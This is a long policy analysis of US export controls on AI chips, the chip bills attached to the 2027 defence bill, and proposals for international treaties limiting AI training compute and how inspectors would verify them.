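Foundries and chip-packaging companies anywhere in the world also now need a licence to transfer certain data-centre chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify, because the status is open only to companies from Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries. Those that don't already have BIS's approval face immediate disruption. The restriction therefore affects Israeli companies, although it was aimed at Chinese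 designers and the administration hasn't accused Israel of diversion.

### A second diffusion rule

Legal 500's "AI Diffusion 2.0" label is partly justified. The new rule again applies worldwide, measures groups of chips in aggregate TPP and requires data centres to check their customers. It also treats some countries differently from others. Exports of advanced chips to about 45 countries now need a licence regardless of the buyer. By default, BIS will approve most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and refuse most that involve China. It will decide on shipments to Malaysia case by case.

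The Emirates' treatment is partly the result of a bilateral deal. Under a May 2025 agreement, BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, and the Emirates promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The Diffusion Rule would have put the country in the middle group, with a limited allocation. Governments can now negotiate for much better terms than that rule offered, but an ally would struggle to predict what terms it could get.

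The new rule differs greatly from the old framework for most friendly countries. A Polish company can now buy even 200,000 H100s without a licence, as long as its data centre stays below the limit for Chinese and other covered customers. The administration removed the caps that had offended allies but kept much of the supervision. A&O Shearman describes the new rule as narrower than the old framework.

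Some lawyers have compared the 12 million TPP limit with the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could obtain each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. The old allowance was for buyers outside the restricted countries, while the new limit applies to what restricted companies can rent. The Diffusion Rule's conditions on renting chips for training began at 10^26 operations, which would take a company with 12 million TPP more than ten years at 40 per cent of peak speed. The new rule is therefore much stricter for Chinese companies that rent chips, though it is much looser for Polish companies that buy them.

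The new rule adds a control on renting chips to the existing control on selling them. BIS runs both and measures the chips in the same unit. But no American export control has counted training operations since BIS removed its control on model weights. Suppliers must now ask who is using their chips, but nobody has to tell BIS how large a model they trained. The rule does not connect a data centre's TPP to the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law, although an operator's records could help check the total a developer reports.

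### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. The licence for new chips has the firmest legal basis, because shipping chips to Malaysia is plainly an export and BIS often makes a licence depend on how the buyer will use an item.

An export is harder to identify when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer without moving its chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". Its regulations already defined a change in an item's end use this way, so the argument has some basis in the text. But BIS said in its 2009 opinion that a cloud provider transfers nothing to its customer. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports every part of the new rule if BIS is now claiming authority to license the service itself.

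BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act adds to that doubt, since the agency would have had less reason to ask for a power it already had. This isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to settle an argument. The Diffusion Rule had addressed remote access more indirectly, by controlling the weights of trained models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if a customer exported a controlled model without a licence. BIS can no longer rely on that argument because the control on weights is gone.

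The 90-day deadline has its own legal problem. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", and BIS could probably refuse an operator new chips without claiming authority over its existing rentals. That would seriously threaten a company that wants to expand, but matter much less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

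BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main user was Chinese. If so, companies may have been breaking the law for three years while relying on BIS's published advice about cloud services. BIS tells companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its statements about past deployments "contestable". BIS could reply that the 2009 opinion was about the provider's service, whereas the 2023 control was about the earlier shipment of chips to the provider. That distinction is reasonable, but BIS could have explained it in 2023, when companies were deciding where to build.

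Companies may struggle to get a court to decide these questions. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control functions from the usual statutory route for challenging federal rules. A company that BIS tried to penalise could still dispute the agency's interpretation, but few will want to take that risk when they depend on BIS for licences. The Remote Access Security Act would settle BIS's authority for the future, but probably not the dispute over what companies did before it became law.

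### Enforcement and Malaysia's response

BIS now has to enforce a rule that other departments wrote, starting with a set of applications it must decide within 90 days. Once it has granted a licence, it will need to know how much computing power the customer is using. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre can confirm that nobody has smuggled them out, but can't see who is logged in. To find that out, BIS needs usage records, which the operator usually holds.

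BIS can impose large penalties when it has evidence, as in June 2026, when the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei. But a shipment leaves customs and transport records with several parties, while a rental may leave records only with the operator and its customer. The presumption of knowledge partly makes up for this, because a data centre that hides its customers risks losing its chip suppliers. The presumption is less effective against an operator that supplies false information, particularly one that has already bought its chips.

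Governments in the affected countries could help by collecting information themselves. In the week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate because BIS will consider the country's enforcement record when reviewing licences. Commerce has also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklisting.

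Malaysia's import figures could help expose a data centre that has fewer chips than it bought. Power figures would be little help in checking compliance with the rental limit, because 757 H100s and their servers draw only about 1 megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. In a 100-megawatt data centre, a Chinese customer could exceed the limit with about 1 per cent of the power, and the centre's total power use would look the same whoever was renting the chips.

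## The chip bills attached to the 2027 US defence bill

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on AI chips as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China and let Congress review licences for weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

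Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include all three chip bills in the defence bill. People close to the talks told Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and its leaders had not released the final text. The most detailed public versions of the first two chip bills are amendments that House members offered in June. The final versions may differ, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed only minimally.

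| | AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip Security Act | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | H.R. 6875, S. 4456 | H.R. 3447 | H.R. 8170, S. 4281 |
| Introduced | House, 18 December 2025; Senate, 30 April 2026 | House, 2025, before OVERWATCH | House, between December 2025 and May 2026; Senate, by the end of April 2026 |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approved 42–2, January 2026 | Approved by mid-July 2026 | Approved by mid-July 2026 |

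The approximate dates are based on the bill numbers, which each chamber assigns in order. Neither chamber appears to have passed any of the three as a separate bill.

### Congressional review of chip sales

Brian Mast introduced OVERWATCH ten days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) likens the bill to Congress's system for reviewing arms sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to send each licence application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution.

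That power is limited because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A president whose officials want to approve a sale will probably veto the resolution. The original bill gave these resolutions priority on the floor, but Mast's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not.

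The committees would still learn about sales much earlier. The H200 licensing records that Mast released in November 2026 covered approvals at least six months old.

The June text divides chips into two groups. "Covered" chips need a licence. They include any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips that exchange data with their memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The memory-speed threshold would cover Nvidia's H20.

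BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, which are those with a TPP of at least 21,000. The H200, at about 16,000, would remain eligible for a licence, while the B200, at 36,000, would not. A lower limit of 4,800 applies to chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,000. Oddly, BIS would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 but could license the H200, which is about three times as fast.

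Before approving the sale of a covered chip, Commerce would have to certify that the buyer doesn't support the Chinese military, and that the sale won't reduce supplies for the American defence industry or harm America's lead in total installed processing power. The last condition addresses Moolenaar's complaint that BIS limits individual chips while China buys them in huge numbers. But every sale to China narrows the lead slightly, so a strict reading would forbid all of them, while a loose one would allow many small sales that add up to a large one. An annual limit on aggregate TPP would be clearer.

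Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, would go further than the bill. According to Lawfare, he thinks the only sensible policy is to stop selling AI chips to China altogether.

The June text would also cancel every existing licence for Chinese buyers. BIS could not issue new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to estimate how many chips China can make and what its developers could achieve with those alone. It would also have to judge whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, as Jensen Huang's case for selling to China implies. BIS would need this kind of evidence to set a limit that follows Chinese production.

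Mast's text also revives part of the AI Diffusion Rule. American companies could send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence if they kept at least half of their aggregate total processing performance (TPP) in the United States, checked their customers and passed yearly audits.

In November the White House added provisions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If the final text clearly gives BIS authority over rented compute, it will remove much of the legal doubt about BIS's November rule.

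### Whether the ban is permanent

Lau and colleagues write that the updated bill would permanently ban the most powerful chips, while Eastland writes that the ban would last at least 18 months.

The June text sets no end date for the ban, but it lets BIS change the limits that define a restricted chip, starting 24 months after Commerce submits its strategy. A majority of an interagency committee would have to approve any change, and Commerce would have to consult Congress at least 30 days before it took effect. If BIS then raised the TPP limit to 40,000, the B200 could become eligible for a licence while the ban on faster chips continued.

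The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a press article on the senator's website, reports that in July senators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. In Mast's text, the only two-year period attached to the ban is the wait before BIS can change the limits. The final version therefore probably keeps a permanent ban and freezes the limits for 18 months, which would make both accounts partly right, but only the final text can settle this. Banks's own announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), is harder to fit with this reading because it says the bill "extends" an existing prohibition for 18 months.

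The length of the freeze also depends on when it starts, and Mast's text sets no deadline for the strategy. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and Commerce took six months to write the strategy, BIS couldn't change the limits until December 2028. Officials who wanted to sell H200s would have a reason to finish the strategy quickly, since they could license nothing until it was done, while officials who opposed the sales could take their time.

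The June text also fixes the definition of TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026. If BIS later improved its formula, the old one would still apply under the statute, much as the clean-air law in Marchant's example relied on ozone standards that were bound to change. BIS could add new measures to the statutory limits after the freeze, but until then it might have to calculate TPP two ways.

### How location checks work

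The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the United States. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered his version in June as another House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. Data-centre chips sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted them.

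The term covers some ordinary methods. An inspector could count the chips at the buyer's site, or an American company that controls its own data centre abroad could certify that none are missing. The bill also lists location checks that use trusted servers known as landmarks.

In such a check, the chip holds a secret key. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip uses the key to sign the number, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

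distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, because light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second and the signal has to go there and back. The chip could be in Singapore but not in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

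A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. But if a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 20 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy, the server can't rule out that the chip is in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, or it may be broken or offline. Huizenga's text lets Commerce require companies to report failed checks, after allowing them reasonable time for repairs.

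The Chip Security Act's location checks work against smuggling, but like an inspector's count, they can't show who is using a chip. The Act therefore also needs the controls on rented compute.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The record would resemble the international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, except that it would omit chips inside the United States, so it couldn't help California check how much compute a local developer had used.

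### The dispute over whether tracking is feasible

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Huizenga's text makes concessions in response. Commerce must consult the industry and choose methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a remote off switch, a mechanism that stops a chip from working in certain places, or a location check that needs new hardware. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

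These concessions make the bill easier to carry out, but they allow a weak version of it. If Commerce decided timing checks weren't ready, it could accept periodic inventories and signed statements instead. A company that had secretly resold its chips might lie in both, so much would depend on how often Commerce sent its own inspectors.

On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report where processors are so that the US government can audit them. Nvidia probably would not have imposed this requirement if it thought location checks couldn't work at all.

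But Nvidia's decision does not show that the checks would work against smugglers. A data centre that wants to keep buying chips has a reason to leave the software running, whereas someone who has smuggled a server into China can remove it. To catch the smuggler, the seller or BIS would have to notice that the chip had stopped reporting and find out why. Nvidia's requirement also covers only one class of customer and leaves the company in control of the system. A law could also cover AMD and other chip designers, and give Commerce the power to check the results.

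The research on hardware supports a similar division between methods that are ready and those that aren't. Ansari counts billing records as ready and on-chip meters as years away. Inspections and inventories need no new technology. Timing checks rely on simple physics, but anyone who extracted a device's key could defeat them by having another device answer from the approved country.

Huizenga's text would have Commerce study such attacks, including what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. The first study would be due two years after enactment, and Commerce could take up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, that requirement might not arrive until December 2030. By the estimate Ansari cites, stronger on-chip controls might not be widespread until about 2034.

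### The machines that make the chips

China could also avoid the limits on chip sales by making more of its own chips. The MATCH Act therefore restricts the machines Chinese chip factories need, many of which come from allied countries. The Dutch firm ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron sells there too.

The bill would first have American officials negotiate with key allies for a period. After that, the administration would have to apply US controls to foreign companies' sales. A Dutch company might then need American permission to sell a Dutch machine to China, even if the Dutch government had no objection.

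The threat could help the negotiators, since an allied government might rather write its own rule than have Washington impose one. But it could make other governments less willing to cooperate with BIS, which needs their help to enforce its rule on rented compute.

An earlier version would have banned companies from maintaining restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, the final version requires them to get American permission instead. This may matter a lot because Chinese factories already own many foreign machines. A ban could reduce their output within a few years, while a permission system lets each administration decide how much maintenance to allow.

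### Why the bills waited for the defence bill

A separate bill needs floor time in both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, had still not received a Senate vote by mid-November. The defence bill comes up every year, and the Senate Armed Services Committee describes the 2027 version as the 66th. Legislators therefore attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone. Fox News reported that the previous year's bill included a system for screening American investment in Chinese technology.

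The disadvantage is that chip policy becomes tied to unrelated disputes. Senate leaders had just put the three chip measures into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill when a vote to open debate on the bill failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July 2026. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

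The House passed its own defence bill eight days later without similar provisions. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Senate's ban on top chips was still a proposed amendment on 23 November.

By December the defence bill itself needed to be attached to other legislation to pass. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that Senate majority leader John Thune planned to combine it with a measure to fund the government beyond 11 December, and possibly with a farm bill. Some Democrats still wanted to use the package to end funding for the war.

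Negotiators from the two chambers write the final defence bill largely in private, and they can add or remove a measure without a separate public vote on it. In 2025 they removed Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer their AI chips to American companies before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate had approved the defence bill containing the act by 77 to 20 that October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

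Nvidia led the lobbying against GAIN AI with White House support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Trump signed the defence bill without the measure on 18 December 2025, the date given in Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. Mast introduced OVERWATCH the same day.

Part of GAIN AI became policy within a month of Banks losing in Congress. His office says that BIS included the bill's core principles in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which prohibits exports that would delay American orders. But BIS can remove that condition as quickly as it added it, which is a good reason for legislators to keep seeking a statute.

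### The Megaspeed investigation

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the chip makers were lobbying again, asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions. This time political opinion turned against them, partly because of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore that the Commerce Department later put on its list of restricted businesses.

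Megaspeed was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

The case became prominent in the autumn of 2026 and gave the bills' sponsors a specific company to cite. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The White House, which had helped remove GAIN AI a year earlier, was now supplying text for OVERWATCH but still had not endorsed any of the three bills.

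Megaspeed probably wasn't the only cause. Senate leaders had accepted the three measures in July, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Trump had also repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, so OVERWATCH's main ban matched a position he already held.

The case also supports some of the bills better than others. If Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted chips, location checks might have exposed it. Controls on remote use would matter if Chinese customers had instead rented the chips remotely. The case has little bearing on chip-making machines, but Senator Pete Ricketts cited it when he called for the MATCH Act, which suggests that the investigation helped by making the whole subject urgent.

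### What a year's delay cost

By early December 2026, OVERWATCH had been pending for just under twelve months, the Chip Security Act for longer, and the Senate's MATCH bill for at least seven months. While OVERWATCH was pending, Nvidia moved from Blackwell to a new generation, Vera Rubin, which left the H200 two generations behind the company's best chips instead of one. BIS issued two major rules in the same period, one allowing H200 sales and one on rented compute.

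The delay didn't force Congress to rewrite OVERWATCH's ban for Vera Rubin, because the ban's limit of 21,000 TPP automatically covers newer, faster chips. The limit is more likely to go out of date because Chinese factories start making chips that reach it, and BIS couldn't respond to that until the freeze ended.

Delay matters more under the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's text applies its main requirement when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad would not be covered until they moved. The stock of chips without a required mechanism would therefore grow every month until the final rule, which Commerce would have a year to write. Commerce could still check older chips under a separate power in the bill, but it would first have to find them.

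### Proposals for a committee on AI

Neither chamber of Congress has a single committee for AI. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking handle export controls, and Huizenga's text would also have the Commerce Department report to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft on frontier models would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

Democratic senators have proposed two ways to bring this work together. John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI. Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers. It would develop proposals that cross policy areas while the existing committees continued with bills that are nearly ready. He also wants the full Senate to vote sooner on bills with broad bipartisan support.

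Van Hollen's last suggestion would help bills like these three the most. OVERWATCH passed its House committee 42 to 2 within about six weeks of its introduction, then waited most of a year for a bill to carry it. A new committee could have made the definitions in the three bills consistent, but it couldn't have gotten them a floor vote. It might have become one more group whose approval the negotiators needed.

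A joint committee could be more useful for connecting the chip bills with the FRONTIER Act. OVERWATCH measures chips in TPP, while the FRONTIER Act measures training in operations, and different committees are responsible for each. A shared staff could work out, for example, whether Commerce's chip records might also help verify a developer's total training compute.

The incoming committee leaders have less reason to want a new panel, since it could take work and influence from them. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. On 1 December, Van Hollen lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee.

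## Proposals for an international agreement on compute

American and European rules can't stop a Chinese company from training a large model on Chinese chips for Chinese users. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed agreements that would limit training everywhere. The most detailed is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025).

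The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It argues that developers probably won't learn to control such a system before they build one, so governments should halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Anyone who thinks the danger is small or distant will find such a halt hard to justify. But the draft covers everything a compute regime needs, because it limits both chips and training and specifies who would change the limits and how inspectors would check compliance.

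### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

| Activity | Limit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any other training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Group of linked chips | Above 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

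The draft agreement would ban new training starting at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that limit.

A developer planning a smaller training run that exceeded 10^22 operations would have to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model seemed dangerous. It could also exempt some uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

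The separate limit for older models exists because companies have already published the weights of many powerful ones. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can try to prevent anyone from improving the models much further.

The draft links its training limits to its chip limit better than any existing law does. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore do small training runs but would need years to finish a prohibited one. The limit for older models, 10^23 FLOP, fits less well, since the same chips would reach it in about 73 days.

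In the US measure, 16 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 253,184. BIS lets a foreign data centre provide Chinese companies with about 47 times that much without a licence. The draft also counts a group of chips as large if its total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which would make it harder to design a chip to avoid the rule, as Nvidia did with the H20 under US export controls.

Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites if necessary and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Companies could keep ownership of their large data centres, while owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

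### Who could change the numbers

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under a director-general would propose changes to the limits, and either government could veto them. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

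That is faster than any update rule in American or European law. Over 30 days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by less than a tenth if *a* is 3, and by about a fifth if it is 16. The technical body could also base its decisions on evaluations of models that developers trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The weak point is that the older, looser limit would return on the thirty-first day if Washington or Beijing refused to confirm a tighter one.

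The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, is an example of how rules are updated when any member can block a change. Members review their control lists every year and normally adopt changes in December, and each then puts the changes into its own law. The lists include a performance limit for computers, which members have raised several times as ordinary machines became faster.

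*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Wassenaar Arrangement as a model for compute, but the Arrangement's record is mixed. Its members, which include Russia but not China, kept the computer limit moving through a yearly review while they broadly trusted each other. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, consensus became much harder to reach, and by 2024 the United States and several allies were adopting controls on quantum computers through their own national laws instead. Raising the computer limit also let exporters sell more, whereas a limit on AI training would usually have to fall, which would disadvantage the governments voting for it.

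An agreement between two governments needs fewer votes than the Wassenaar Arrangement does, but these two are the main rivals in AI and could deadlock. Negotiators could reduce that risk by letting an official's emergency change stay in force unless both governments voted to remove it. However, both might refuse to sign an agreement that gave an official so much power.

The technical body would also need a way to choose each new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This method resembles MIRI's measure of catch-up progress and has the same weakness, which is that developers can train models to do well on the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin to allow for such imprecision.

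### Slowing the drift by restricting research

American and European update rules adjust a compute limit as the technology changes. The MIRI draft would also slow the technology by prohibiting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would undermine inspections.

Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that *a* is about 3. At that rate, the smallest group of chips that inspectors monitor would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to keep the same assurance, until home computers became a concern. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A jump like that could make a limit obsolete before the technical body had any warning.

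If research restrictions reduced *a* from 3 to 1.2, the drift would take almost four years to reach a factor of two, instead of seven and a half months. A slow update rule would then matter much less. Without research restrictions, even the draft's 30-day procedure would only let governments keep lowering the limit until they could no longer enforce it.

Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so monitoring them is conceivable. But a new training method can fit in a short document, and a secret research group leaves far fewer traces than a data centre. Interviews would also reveal less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

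The agreement would have serious drawbacks. Society would lose whatever medical, scientific and economic benefits more capable general models might have brought. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and investors who had paid for data centres in the expectation of better models could lose a great deal. Researchers would lose some of their freedom to choose and publish their work, and in the United States they would probably challenge the restrictions under the First Amendment. Because many advances in efficiency help small, harmless models as well as large ones, the list of approved methods could also hold back developers who have no interest in superintelligence.

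The draft acknowledges most of these drawbacks and says that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its case for restricting research anyway depends on how likely and how near the catastrophe is. It treats even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as intolerable, and on that premise the drawbacks are easy to justify. Governments that think the risk is much lower could reasonably prefer to limit large training runs and accept that the limit will weaken.

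### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. The four that set compute limits are the MIRI draft, the "Compute Pause Button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table adds approximate H100 equivalents for the last two.

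| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Chip clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100s |

The proposed limits differ partly because the proposals have different aims. The two with the highest limits would license training between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so companies could keep building models near the present frontier under supervision. The MIRI draft would ban all of that training. It sets its limit below the best recent models to leave a margin for error and for progress that escapes the research restrictions.

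Although their numbers differ, the proposals are all meant to stop developers from building systems that nobody can control. They disagree about how close today's models are to that point, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. The figure of 10^25 is less firm than it looks in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

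A thousandfold difference between limits would also matter less over time. If *a* stayed at 3, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a little over six years after an agreement began would be about as capable as one trained with 10^27 at the start. If *a* were 16, the same gain would take two and a half years. Without restrictions on research, choosing the lowest limit over the highest would therefore delay a given level of capability by a few years.

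Two proposals with the same training limit can also differ in practice. *Keep the Future Human* would cap a cluster's speed at 10^20 operations per second, which would allow a training run to reach the limit of 10^27 operations in about four months. *A Narrow Path* would cap speed at 10^19, so the same run would take more than three years. Its speed cap would stop most developers well before its training limit did.

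### How inspectors would check compliance

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping declared chips from doing prohibited work, making sure new chips go to declared sites, and finding undeclared chips.

Inspectors could begin the first task with existing methods. They could visit data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. On-chip mechanisms could make these checks less intrusive but aren't yet secure enough. If inspectors still had doubts, the owner could switch the chips off, which is a reliable check but stops all the work they were doing.

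New chips are easier to track because few companies make them or their parts. Only three, for example, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories and follow them to their destinations. China's own chip makers complicate this, but an agreement that included China would cover them too.

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest task. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

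Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on which limit the agreement sets. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming 16-bit training at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
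| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years | Has cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Satellites can usually find it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Difficult to hide |

The MIRI draft's prohibition is the strictest proposal and by far the hardest to verify. Inspectors would have to find sites with only a few hundred chips to enforce it against a determined cheat, and no known method does this reliably. They could enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP mainly by finding sites with tens of thousands of chips.

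Even the figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain, because it rests on a single open study. In that study, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide more than 10,000 chips by disguising a site.

Scher and colleagues recognise that small sites are hard to find, so they would use sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections as well as satellites. A secret programme would need staff, suppliers and electricity, any of which could expose it. These methods would probably deter most companies, but they offer less assurance against a government that controls the police and press.

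### Whether the opportunity is running out

Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues that governments could lose the ability to make such an agreement work. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August, he assumes that officials might one day want to restrain AI and asks what could stop them.

Better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to find. Better methods of training across many sites would let them combine such clusters. Smuggling and ordinary sales would spread chips to more owners and countries. If someone trained a dangerous model anyway, governments would also have to control its use. That is much harder than controlling training, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The developer could promise to delete the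 weights, but other countries could not confirm that no copies remained.

Some of these changes are harder to undo than others. Barnett thinks a government could reverse its refusal to admit inspectors, but nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. He also thinks governments should act early because there will be no clear signal that the last chance has passed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, except that acting later may be impossible as well as difficult.

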